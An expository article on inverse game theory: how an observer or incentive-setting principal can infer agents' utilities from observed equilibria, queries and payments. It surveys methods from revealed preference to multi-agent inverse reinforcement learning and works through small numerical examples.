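# Inferring the goals of agents in a multi-agent system from queries and observed equilibria

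## The problem: learning what agents want from what they do

Game theory studies situations in which the result for each participant depends on what all of them choose. It usually takes what the participants want as known and works out how they will act. In the inverse problem, an outsider watches a group of agents, who may be people, firms or computer programs, and tries to work out what each of them wants.

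The outsider is called the principal, the economists' word for someone who sets incentives for others. Some principals have only passive observation, meaning data on behaviour they did nothing to bring about. Others can make queries. A query is one deliberate change, such as a new tax or payment, together with the response the principal observes.

### Agents, goals and equilibrium

Each agent has a set of actions, and an action profile lists one action for every agent. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, mention a business manager and an auditor. The manager can prepare the books or leave them sloppy, and the auditor can audit or not, so there are four action profiles. The manager wants an audit only when the books are ready, while the auditor wants to catch sloppy books.

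Theorists write an agent's goal as either a utility function or a logical goal. A utility function gives each profile a number, or payoff, which is higher for profiles the agent prefers. A logical goal is a formula that the agent wants to make true. *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with three true-or-false variables, p, q and r. Agent 1 controls p and wants q to be true. Agent 2 controls q and r and is content if either is true. Agent 1 therefore has no control over whether its goal is met, which depends on whether agent 2 chooses to make q true.

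A best response is an action that gives an agent the most utility, given what the others do. If an audit is certain, the manager's best response is to prepare. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing only its own choice. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. The manager and the auditor have no equilibrium in definite actions, because in each of the four combinations of actions, one of them would gain by switching. Their only equilibrium is mixed, which means that each chooses at random with particular probabilities.

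In a correlated equilibrium, a go-between privately recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying. A traffic light plays this role for two drivers at a crossing. The driver who sees green expects the other to stop, and the driver who sees red expects the other to go, so both obey.

Real agents make mistakes and learn as they go, and two weaker models of behaviour allow for this. Under quantal response, an agent is more likely to take better actions but does not always take the best one. In the common logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(u/μ), where u is the action's expected utility and μ measures the noise. If two actions have utilities that differ by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when μ is 1, and almost always when μ is 0.1.

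A no-regret learner is an agent whose average shortfall against its best fixed action goes to zero over time. Think of a commuter who chooses between car and train each morning and, at the end of the year, compares her total with what "always car" or "always train" would have brought. In symbols, agent i's regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over a of Σₜ [uᵢ(a, others' actions in round t) − uᵢ(actual profile in round t)],

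and the agent has no regret if R(T)/T goes to zero. Typical learning algorithms keep R(T) to the order of √T, so the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is around a hundredth of a unit. Nothing in this definition requires the agent to settle down. But Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, recall a classical result: if every agent learns like this, the group's play, averaged over time, approaches a correlated equilibrium or a looser relative of one.

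### Why a group is harder than one agent

A single agent's choices can reveal its preferences almost directly. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals that she prefers the one she bought. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) starts from this idea. The shopper chooses from the bundles that her income can buy at current prices.

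In a game, an agent's choices no longer directly reveal its preferences. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that market models define a person's preferences over her own choices, while a game defines them over whole action profiles. An agent controls only its own part of the profile. In a two-player game, for example, it picks a row of the payoff table while the other player picks the column.

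Suppose two firms can each keep prices high or cut them. Each earns 3 if both keep them high and 1 if both cut. If only one cuts, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Cutting is the best response to anything the rival does, so both cut and earn 1. An observer who assumed the firms wanted this outcome would be wrong, since both would prefer that they both keep prices high. The observer also sees only half of the relevant comparisons, because both firms always cut and so never show what they would do if their rival kept prices high.

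Agents' goals are harder still to learn when there are several equilibria. In *Boolean Games*, Adiga, Kraus and colleagues (2020) describe two agents who each control one true-or-false variable and both want the variables to be equal. Setting both to false is an equilibrium, and so is setting both to true, whatever taxes the principal imposes. If the agents always choose false, the principal may never find out how they value the other outcomes.

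One solution is to give every agent but one a single available action. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary menu, and its choices show what it prefers. According to *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2013), the economist Yves Sprumont, who first extended revealed preference to games, required data of this kind. A laboratory can produce such data, but elsewhere a principal can seldom restrict a whole group to study one member, so most methods have to work when all the agents are choosing at once.

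### Strategic equivalence: what no behaviour reveals

Some facts about an agent's utility stay hidden however cleverly the principal watches or intervenes. Take agent i's utility function uᵢ and add a term that depends only on the others' actions:

uᵢ′(a) = uᵢ(a) + wᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where a is the action profile and a₋ᵢ is the part of it that the other agents choose. Whatever the others do, the new term adds the same amount to each of agent i's actions. The differences between its actions stay as they were, and so do its best responses. Regret depends on those differences too, which is why Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, ask their principal to learn utilities only up to such a term.

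Two games are strategically equivalent if each agent's utilities in the two games differ only in this way. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) gives the same definition and credits the notion to a 1996 paper by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. Goals are identifiable from a given kind of data if that data is enough, in principle, for the principal to recover them up to strategic equivalence. The query complexity is the number of queries the principal needs to recover them to a stated precision.

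Zhang and colleagues consider this much knowledge sufficient for most practical purposes. It is sufficient for predicting or steering behaviour, because equivalent games have the same Nash and correlated equilibria, but not for judging whether the agents are well off. If each of the two firms in the earlier example gets an extra 10 whenever its rival cuts prices, both cutting earns each firm 11, the best result in the table. In the original game, both firms would have paid to avoid that outcome. The firms behave identically in the two games, so a principal who wants to know whether to rescue them has to ask someone or find evidence other than their choices.

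An agent's behavior may also fail to reveal the scale of its utility. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, notes that a player's best responses stay the same if all her dollar payoffs are multiplied by 5, or if 10 dollars are added to her payoff in every outcome where her opponent plays his third strategy. He then proves that, among transformations that treat each player's payoff in each profile separately, only these two kinds of operations and their combinations preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. Quantal response does not determine the scale by itself, because multiplying both the utilities and the noise μ by 5 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. But if a payment of known size simply adds to an agent's utility, the principal can determine the scale by measuring the agent's other concerns against that payment.

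Tewolde's result covers transformations that work in every game. In a particular game, many other changes to the payoffs can preserve the observed equilibrium, so a principal who sees only that equilibrium usually falls well short of identifying the game up to equivalence and scale. In the extreme case, payoffs of zero everywhere are compatible with any equilibrium, as *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out.

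### One query in a two-by-two game

The manager and the auditor are enough to show what a query buys. Let the manager choose the row and the auditor the column. The manager's payoffs are:

| | Column 1: audit | Column 2: no audit |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: prepare | A11 | A12 |
| Row 2: sloppy | A21 | A22 |

Only two payoff differences affect what the manager does. Let d1 = A11 − A21, the advantage of prepared books when there is an audit, and d2 = A22 − A12, the advantage of sloppy books when there is not. Both are positive, and the auditor gains by auditing sloppy books and leaving prepared ones alone, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

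The principal watches for a long time and sees the auditor choose column 1 with probability 0.6. Since the manager mixes, it must be indifferent between its rows; if preparing were better on average, it would always prepare. Hence

0.6 d1 = 0.4 d2,

or d2 = 1.5 d1. The pair (2, 3) fits, and so does (20, 30). More watching only confirms the 0.6 to more decimal places.

Now the principal pays the manager 1 unit whenever it chooses row 1. Play settles again, and the auditor chooses column 1 with probability 0.4. The manager is indifferent once more, this time with the payment included:

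0.4 d1 − 0.6 d2 + 1 = 0.

Substituting d2 = 1.5 d1 gives 0.5 d1 = 1, so d1 = 2 and d2 = 3. Observation gave the ratio of d2 to d1, and one query then determined their values. The four entries of the table remain unknown because strategically equivalent tables produce the same behavior. For example, a manager with A11 = 2, A22 = 3 and zeros elsewhere behaves exactly like one with 12 and −7 in the top row and 10 and −4 in the bottom row.

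To learn the manager's payoffs, the principal pays the manager and watches the auditor, because the equilibrium audit rate is the one that makes the manager indifferent between preparing and not preparing. At the old audit rate of 0.6, the payment makes preparing strictly better, but a manager who always prepared would leave the auditor nothing to catch, so 0.6 is no longer an equilibrium rate. The audit rate must fall to 0.4, where preparing is worth less and the manager is indifferent again. The manager's equilibrium probability of preparing doesn't change, because it depends on the auditor's payoffs, which the principal hasn't altered. Rasmusen (1996), in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, makes the same point with a tennis match, in which changing one of the receiver's payoffs leaves the receiver's own equilibrium probabilities unchanged. To learn the auditor's payoffs,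 the principal would have to pay the auditor and watch the manager.

The size of the payment affects how much the principal learns. With a payment t for row 1, the audit probability is (d2 − t)/(d1 + d2), which is t/(d1 + d2) lower than without the payment. In the example, a payment of one unit lowers it by 0.2, so the sum of the differences is 5. A payment of 4 would exceed d2. The manager would then always prepare, the auditor would never audit, and the principal would learn only that d2 is no more than 4. A tiny payment keeps the equilibrium mixed but moves it so little that the change is hard to measure. To estimate the drop with a standard error of a tenth of its size, the principal needs about 1,200 independent observations before the payment and as many after it if the payment is 1 unit, and about 120,000 each time if it is a tenth of a unit.

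All of this assumes that the agents actually reach the mixed equilibrium, which is a strong assumption. So and Ma cite a long line of work in which simple learning rules fail to converge to mixed equilibria, though they can in some games, including zero-sum ones. Human subjects also depart from the equilibrium prediction. Goeree and colleagues reexamine an experiment by Jack Ochs, who set one of the row player's payoffs to 1, 4 or 9 in a game much like this one. In equilibrium the row player should choose "up" half the time in all three versions, while the column player's probability of "right" rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9. But Ochs's row players chose "up" more often when their own payoff for it was higher. Quantal response predicts an effect in that direction but overestimates it, and Goeree and colleagues get a better fit by adding risk aversion. With players like these, the arithmetic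 above would generally return the wrong d1 and d2 without any sign of the error.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest work on this problem is the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Its central result is a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Given a list of a consumer's purchases and the prices at the time, some increasing and continuous utility function explains them all if and only if the list contains no cycle in which the consumer reveals a preference for one bundle over a second, the second over a third, and so on back to the first, with at least one of these preferences strict. Dziewulski and colleagues stress that the function must be increasing, because a constant utility function explains any purchases. Barman and colleagues face the same problem in games, so they require each observed choice to be strictly better than its alternatives.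 Otherwise, payoffs of zero for every outcome would explain any observed choices.

Computer scientists first studied this problem through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a single agent's rewards from its behavior, and then through inverse game theory, which infers the utility functions that could have produced an observed equilibrium. According to Barbara and colleagues, Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers introduced inverse game theory in 2015. In its basic form, it relies only on observation.

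The idea of asking questions has a separate origin in the theory of learning logical formulas. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) compared several kinds of questions that a learner might ask a teacher. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and the teacher says whether it belongs to the unknown concept. For a formula, the learner chooses a truth value for each variable and the teacher says whether those values make the formula true.

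The idea of a principal who could put such questions to a group of agents came from work with a different purpose. *Incentive Engineering for Boolean Games* (Endriss, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) studied an outside principal who taxes agents with logical goals to push them towards an outcome it likes. Wooldridge and colleagues published the full version two years later. In the small case above, suppose agent 2 must pay 10 units to make q true but nothing to make r true. Agent 2 picks r, and agent 1 doesn't achieve its goal. If the principal taxes r heavily enough, agent 2 switches to q and both agents achieve their goals. But agents in this model put their goals ahead of saving money, so no tax could make agent 2 set both variables to false.

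Wooldridge and colleagues assumed that the principal knows every agent's goal from the start. But a principal who does not know the goals can use the limit on taxes to learn them, because an agent that pays a tax it could have avoided shows that its goal was at stake. Adiga and colleagues did this in 2020 and likened their taxation queries to membership queries. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for utility functions, with payments instead of taxes and no-regret learners instead of agents at equilibrium.

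### Four questions that decide the method

Methods in this field differ so much that comparing their results makes little sense until one knows what each takes for granted.

The principal may be unable to change anything, or it may be able to set prices, taxes or payments, recommend actions, choose the state from which the agents start, or move first and let them react. Adiga and colleagues also let their principal inhibit chosen agents, which then ignore their goals and only minimise tax. They acknowledge that this much control seems unrealistic, and show cases in which inference might fail without it.

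Papers differ in what they let the principal observe. Zhang and colleagues let it observe each agent's choice probabilities, though they argue that sampled actions would work almost as well. Barbara and colleagues give their observer only samples, one pair of actions at a time. Yorulmaz and Başar's principal, which they call a mediator, sees a single realised outcome per round, even in games with many stages. In Adiga and colleagues' main setting, the principal also learns whether each uninhibited agent achieved its goal, which few real agents would volunteer.

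Nash equilibrium is the traditional assumption about how agents behave, but Yorulmaz and Başar give two reasons to doubt it: equilibria can be very hard to compute in large games, and agents who adapt under changing conditions may never get near one. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) prove that when a leader moves first and a follower responds, the follower's utilities are actually easier to learn if it is boundedly rational. A perfectly rational follower's choices show only which action is best, but if a follower errs more often when the actions are closer in value, its error rates also show how much better the best action is.

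Methods for inferring agents' goals differ in how much they try to recover. The most modest give a yes or no answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), for example, sets out a test of whether several agents' responses to an outside influence fit a Nash equilibrium for some utility functions of a certain kind. Barbara and colleagues seek the full set of payoffs that fit the observed play, while Zhang and colleagues seek one utility function per agent, correct to within a stated error up to strategic equivalence. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) aims to recover only the set of equilibria in which no agent randomizes, not the payoffs. That set shows where the same agents could settle again under the same rules, but it is of little use to a principal who is about to tax them, because two games with the same equilibria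 today can have different equilibria after the tax.

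## When the principal can only watch: payoffs from observed equilibria

A principal that can only observe the agents has to rely on inverse game theory, which means assuming that they have settled into an equilibrium and looking for payoffs that would keep them there. Many different payoffs usually fit the observed behavior, and methods differ mainly in how they handle this ambiguity.

### One inequality for each deviation

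The principal records how often each action profile occurs. Write σ(a) for the frequency of profile a. If play is a correlated equilibrium, no agent would gain by using action y every time it now uses action x. For each agent i and each pair of actions x and y, this gives

Σ σ(x, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do. A Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequalities, since it is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents choose independently. The principal knows the frequencies, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown payoffs, and an ordinary linear-programming solver can find a solution. Seven drivers who each choose among four routes produce 84 inequalities, twelve per driver. The principal never has to compute an equilibrium, which can be much harder.

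Setting every payoff to zero satisfies all 84 inequalities. Ruling out that solution does not help much, because the data may not constrain most of the payoffs. For example, the two firms that always cut their prices yield only one useful inequality each.

### Payoffs with few parameters

One remedy is to assume that the payoffs have a known form with few unknowns. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, study such games. In a congestion game, for example, the delay on a road depends only on how many agents use it, and in a graphical game an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. With seven drivers and four routes, an unrestricted game has 4⁷ = 16,384 action profiles and one payoff per driver in each, or 114,688 payoffs. If the routes share no roads and the delay on each depends only on the number of drivers using it, 28 numbers determine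 all of these payoffs.

For such games, Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to find payoffs that fit a given correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game's description. The principal must already know the game's structure. Working out both the payoffs and who is whose neighbour is a harder problem.

The principal often assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of features it can measure, so only the weights are unknown. Suppose drivers dislike both travel time and fuel use, with the same weights for everyone. One driver's route takes 30 minutes and burns 3 litres, and switching alone to another route would have taken her 36 minutes and 2 litres. She declined to spend 6 more minutes to save a litre, so a litre is worth at most 6 minutes to her. A second driver chooses a 40-minute route that burns 2 litres over a 38-minute route that burns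 3, so a litre is worth at least 2 minutes. Since the drivers share the same weights, the value of a litre is between 2 and 6 minutes. Seeing the same two choices again would not narrow this range, but seeing a driver face a different trade-off could.

Zero weights still fit the observed equilibria, and so does any positive multiple of weights that fit. The principal therefore fixes the scale, for instance by requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1. The larger risk is that the principal assumes the wrong form for the payoffs. If drivers also avoid a route because it feels dangerous, a principal that models only time and fuel will mistake their fear for a concern about time or fuel.

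### Choosing by regret and entropy

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, also assume that payoffs are weighted sums of features, but they start by predicting behaviour and obtain the weights in the process. For a deviation f, such as "use route 2 whenever you would have used route 1", let r_f(σ) be the average change in the features that it would cause. With weights w, the agent's regret for not deviating is w · r_f(σ). Let R(σ, w) be the largest regret over all agents and deviations.

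Since the principal does not know the true weights, Waugh and colleagues require their prediction σ̂ to have no more regret than the observed play σ̃ whatever the weights are:

R(σ̂, w) ≤ R(σ̃, w) for every w.

This requirement is provably equivalent to a finite list of linear conditions, although it appears to involve infinitely many. For each deviation f, the vector r_f(σ̂) must be a weighted average of the vectors r_g(σ̃) that the principal has computed from the data.

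Many predictions pass this test, including the observed frequencies themselves. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ σ̂(a) log σ̂(a), which spreads probability as evenly as the conditions allow. Among all predictions that pass, it has the smallest worst-case log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what then happens. The solution has the form

σ̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ_f λ_f · r_f(a)),

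where each λ_f is itself a vector of weights. Outcomes that would leave agents with large regrets get low probability, and averaging the λ_f gives an estimate of w. If every λ_f were zero, all outcomes would be equally likely, so zero weights survive only if completely random play would pass the regret test.

The method needs surprisingly little data, because it uses the observations only to estimate the vectors r_f. With |Φ| deviations and K features,

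(2/ε²) · log(2|Φ|K/δ)

observed rounds are enough to bring the error in regret below ε, relative to its largest possible size, with probability at least 1 − δ. For seven drivers, four routes, four features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,900 rounds. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of action profiles but add fewer than 30 rounds to the bound.

Waugh and colleagues simulated such a game with drivers who cared mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel. Their method came close to its best accuracy after 16 rounds. Counting how often each profile occurred became more accurate than their method only after about 10,000 rounds. Their method also predicted better than a logistic model in four altered versions of the game.

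In a longer version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) add two tests on real decisions. In the first, students in groups of four repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. With only expected payoffs as features, the method predicted their choices better than logistic regression at every sample size. When both methods could also use summaries of earlier rounds, logistic regression did better on small samples.

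The second test used 2,205 records of six hotel chains opening or closing hotels in forty Texas counties. Compared with a baseline that ignored the counties' features, the method reduced log loss by 6.3%, against 2.6% for logistic regression and 4.3% for a method that treated each chain as a lone decision-maker. All three predicted equally well whether any chain would act, so the method's advantage came entirely from predicting which one would. These results suggest that the strategic part of the model reflects something real about the chains' behavior, but they don't show that the recovered weights are right, since nobody knows the chains' true payoffs.

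Another way to pick one answer is to take the incenter of the set of weights that fit, as Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) do in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*. The incenter is roughly the point farthest from all the set's edges, so small errors in the data are least likely to rule it out. In the fuel example, if we treat the two weights as a direction in the plane and measure distance by angle, a litre is worth about 3.1 minutes at the incenter.

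A principal can also change the model of behaviour. Under quantal response, payoffs of zero predict that agents choose all their actions equally often, so they no longer explain everything. If the manager of the earlier example prepares the books with probability x and the auditor audits with probability y, the logit rule gives

log(x / (1 − x)) = [y · d1 − (1 − y) · d2] / μ.

This is still one equation for two unknowns, even if the principal knows the noise μ. The principal can get more equations only by observing play in varying circumstances. *What game are we playing?* (2017) trains a model to predict the payoffs from each game's context, checking the predictions against the actions of agents in a logit equilibrium.

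### Keeping every payoff table that fits

All these rules add something that is not in the data. Barbara and colleagues estimate the whole feasible payoff set instead of picking one member. The set contains every pair of payoff tables, with entries between −1 and 1, that makes the two agents' strategies an equilibrium. A principal who has the set can separate conclusions that hold throughout it from those that depend on which member is picked. In the audit example, the ratio of d2 to d1 is the same throughout the set, but their sizes vary.

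In their procedure, the principal records m rounds, computes how often each agent took each action, and returns every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. Linear inequalities describe this set of tables. The hard part is determining how large m must be for the estimated set to come within ε of the true one in Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every table in either set has a close neighbour in the other.

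Two nearly identical behaviors can fit very different sets of payoffs, as a two-action example shows. Suppose the column agent always plays column 1, and let g be the row agent's payoff from row 2 minus its payoff from row 1 in that column. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so g lies between −2 and 2. If the row agent always plays row 2, every g from 0 to 2 fits. If it plays row 1 once in a million rounds, it must be indifferent between the rows, so only g = 0 fits. A table that gives 1 for row 2 and −1 for row 1 fits the first behavior, but the nearest table that fits the second differs from it by 1 in both entries. A principal who watched either behavior for a thousand rounds would most likely see only row 2.

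Barbara and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For exact equilibria, there is a case in which the principal needs at least on the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π))

rounds for every π between 0 and 1, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With δ = 0.05 this is about 3,000 rounds for π = 0.001 and 3 million for π = 0.000001. Since π can be as small as one likes, no finite number of rounds is enough, and the set is unlearnable.

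The problem becomes learnable if every action that an agent uses at all has at least some minimum probability π_min. With n actions per agent, the number of rounds is then at least on the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions are in use, and the second is the number needed to measure their frequencies. With ten actions, π_min = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002, the terms are about 300 and 3.2 million, ignoring constant factors. The simple procedure achieves this rate up to constants and logarithms, so no other analysis of the same data could do much better. But the principal cannot confirm the assumption behind it from the data, because an action that never appears may be one the agent never takes or one it takes very rarely.

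The proof also shows that the principal infers each agent's payoffs from the other agent's behaviour, as in the audit example. Once the principal knows which actions the agents use, the error in one agent's payoffs is at most four times the total error in the other agent's frequencies.

Real agents seldom play an exact equilibrium. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no agent could gain more than α on average by switching, and this tolerance removes the sudden jump. If the row agent plays row 1 with probability π, the values of g consistent with its play run from −α/(1 − π) to α/π, limited to the interval [−2, 2]. With α = 0.1, g can be anywhere from about −0.1 to 2, whether the agent never plays row 1 or plays it once in a million rounds.

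A small α is still expensive. With α = 0.1, g can be as high as 2 when π is 0.05 but only 1.67 when π is 0.06. With α = 0.01, the same drop occurs between π = 0.005 and π = 0.006, and telling these two apart takes about ten times as many rounds. Barbara and colleagues prove that the worst case requires at least on the order of

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

rounds, and that their procedure achieves this when ε is small. To assume that the agents are ten times closer to an exact equilibrium is therefore to need ten times as much data. A principal who believes that play is exact can still choose a small positive α and estimate the corresponding larger set. That set contains the true payoffs, along with more false ones.

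### When the observations contradict each other

Measurement errors or agents' mistakes can leave the principal with no solution except zero. In the earlier example, a litre of fuel was worth between 2 and 6 minutes to the drivers. Suppose a third driver burns an extra litre to save one minute, which implies that a litre is worth at most 1 minute. No positive weights then satisfy all three inequalities.

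The principal can instead look for the weights that minimize the drivers' total regret. If the weights must sum to 1, the best answer is that a litre is worth 2 minutes. If the principal fixes the weight on time at 1 and lets the weight on fuel vary, any value from 1 to 2 minutes does equally well. The choice of scale didn't affect the answer when the data were consistent, but it does here.

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, develop this approach for agents who choose quantities, such as how much to produce. For an observed profile x̂ and candidate parameters θ, their suboptimality loss is

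ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, x̂₋ᵢ; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂; θ)],

the total that the agents could gain if each switched alone to its best response. They average this over all observations. If the utilities are linear in θ, the loss is convex, so a search that goes steadily downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. At each step, the algorithm computes every agent's best response under the current parameters, compares its features with those of the observed action, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. It never has to solve for an equilibrium.

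The usual method for continuous choices, the inverse variational inequality, uses the slopes of the agents' utilities. At an equilibrium, no agent can raise its utility by moving slightly in any feasible direction, so the method looks for parameters that satisfy this condition at the observed points. Small errors in the observations can badly distort the fit. Suppose a firm can produce any quantity x from 0 to 1, its profit falls by (x − 0.5)²/2 as it moves away from its best quantity of 0.5, and the principal mistakenly records 0.55. Under the correct profit function, the suboptimality loss is 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. The slope method multiplies the slope at the recorded point, 0.05, by the distance to the far end of the feasible range, 0.55, which gives 0.0275, or 22 times as much. According to Feik and colleagues, the slope method can avoid such penalties by flattening the fitted utilities until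 the model barely distinguishes one quantity from another.

They also prove that

(μ − L/2) · (prediction error) ≤ suboptimality loss ≤ slope loss,

where the prediction error is the squared distance from the observed profile to the nearest equilibrium of the fitted model. L bounds how sharply an agent's own utility curves, and μ measures how strongly the game's incentives pull play towards a single equilibrium. The left-hand side guarantees something only if μ is greater than L/2. If an agent's utility is linear in its own choice, the two losses are equal and the new one has no advantage. Mixed strategies in finite games are of this kind, because expected utility is linear in an agent's own probabilities.

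Their experiment simulates Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total supply rises. They generated 50 games, each with 20 firms, 7 markets and up to 314 unknown parameters. For each game they fitted both methods to 20 noisy equilibria under varying demand and tested the predictions on 50 new demand conditions. With almost no noise, both methods predicted nearly perfectly. When the noise exceeded about 5% of the equilibrium quantities, the slope method's error rose sharply, while the suboptimality method's error grew slowly. Under heavy noise, extra observations made the slope method worse and the suboptimality method better.

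This is good evidence about noise, but the simulated firms had exactly the kind of utilities that the method assumes. Feik and colleagues also point out that a model with the wrong parameters can predict perfectly if several sets of parameters produce the same equilibria.

### A test with two drivers at a crossing

*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares three methods on the game of chicken, in which two drivers reach a crossing and each can go or wait. One is an older linear-programming method that looks for weights under which the observed frequencies are roughly a correlated equilibrium. The paper introduces the other two, which both use maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed actions most probable.

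The first method assumes that the drivers play a correlated equilibrium. In a two-by-two game like this one, the set of correlated equilibria has five corners, whose positions depend on one ratio of payoff differences for each driver. The method fits the two ratios and a mixture of the corners. The second method assumes that each driver responds to the other's last action according to a logit rule, and fits the long-run frequencies that result.

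The first two experiments drew data from a correlated equilibrium with known weights. The table gives the average absolute error in the recovered weights.

| Data | Linear programming | Correlated-equilibrium likelihood | Logit-response likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, 500 rounds | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| Chicken, 1,000 rounds | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.433 |
| Chicken, 2,000 rounds | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
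| Traffic, 2,000 rounds | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |

The chicken results are weak. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one driver and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so guessing 0.5 for all of them would give an average error of 0.15. More data may not help, because the frequencies of the four outcomes give only three independent numbers, while the correlated-equilibrium model has six unknowns (two ratios and four free mixture weights).

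The traffic data came from SUMO, a traffic simulator, and the drivers' speeds and distances varied between encounters. This variation gives the principal different trade-offs to compare, which may be why the correlated-equilibrium method did so well on this data. Linear programming's error was only slightly below 0.125, the error from guessing zero for every weight.

In a third experiment, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues used a signal to direct each simulated driver, and the drivers obeyed. The correlated-equilibrium method predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, compared with 41.8% for linear programming. When the drivers acted independently, without the signal, the two methods based on correlated equilibrium no longer fitted well. The logit method predicted 72.6% of these actions correctly, but the researchers report no accuracy for the other methods on the same data. Each of their own methods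 did best where its assumption about behaviour was roughly true, and a principal who only watches has to make such an assumption before knowing the payoffs.

### Games that last many steps

When agents' actions affect the situations they face later, multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers each agent's reward, its payoff at each step, from records of their play. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to one agent at a time. The principal first estimates how every agent behaves in each situation. For each agent in turn, it then treats the others as part of the environment, with their behaviour fixed at the estimates, and applies a single-agent method. The observed play is then approximately an equilibrium under the recovered rewards.

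Errors in the first step can have a large effect. If future rewards shrink by a factor γ at each time step, the error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Still, the method worked reasonably well in a simulated pursuit game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and the other tries to keep it away. Agents trained on the recovered rewards had a regret of 0.067, compared with 41.3 for random behaviour. Copying the observed behaviour gave a regret of 0.032, so a principal who only wanted to reproduce the play would not need to infer rewards.

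The recovered rewards can be badly misleading. Fu and colleagues applied the method to a game of chicken in which one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. In the true game, each driver loses 10 if both go straight. For the second driver, the method recovered a reward of 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving, whatever the first driver did. This reward fits the observed play perfectly but leaves out the loss from a crash, which is the only reason for the first driver to swerve.

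Fu and colleagues suggest watching the same agent with different partners, so that it has to respond to actions that would not appear in a single equilibrium. Alternatively, the principal can consider only games in which equilibrium behaviour determines the payoffs. In common auction formats, for example, equilibrium bids determine the bidders' unknown valuations under mild assumptions.

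## Setting the agents' states and reading their next move: response rules in networks

A principal that can put the agents into any state and see what they do next can learn far more than it could from observing equilibria alone. It recovers each agent's response rule, which determines how the agent reacts to its neighbors.

### Response rules and goals

The usual model is a synchronous dynamical system. The agents form a network, and each is in state 0 or 1, such as working or striking. At every step, all the agents update at the same time, each responding to its own state and its neighbours' states. Under a threshold rule, an agent moves to state 1 if at least t of these states are 1, and to state 0 otherwise. A symmetric rule is any rule that depends only on the number of 1s. Someone who goes to a bar if between three and ten friends were there last night follows a symmetric rule but not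 a threshold rule.

A fixed point is a set of agents' states that the rules leave unchanged. If the rules are best responses, it is a Nash equilibrium. *Learning the Behavior of a Dynamical System via a “20 Questions” Approach* (Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with six agents. Agents 1, 5 and 6 have a threshold of 1, the others have a threshold of 2, and only agent 3 starts in state 1. At the first step, agents 1, 5 and 6 move to state 1 because they are neighbours of agent 3, while agent 3 drops to 0 because the only 1 it counts is its own. At the second step, agent 3 returns to state 1 and agent 2 also moves to 1. Agent 4 never counts enough 1s to move. After the second step, the system stays at this fixed point.

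A query in this model sets the state of every agent, and the principal then reads every agent's next state.

Suppose an agent acts in its own interest, and let g(k) be what it gains from choosing 1 rather than 0 when it sees k ones. A threshold of 3 shows that g(k) is negative for k < 3 and nonnegative for k ≥ 3, but not how large it is. Two workers may both join a strike once three colleagues have, although one would lose an hour's pay by striking too early and the other would lose her job. To tell them apart, the principal would again need a payment of known size.

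A response rule may also have nothing to do with a goal. Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues mention the spread of Ebola as one application, and people do not become infected by choosing a best response. The principal therefore needs some reason beyond the response rule itself to believe that the agents are choosing.

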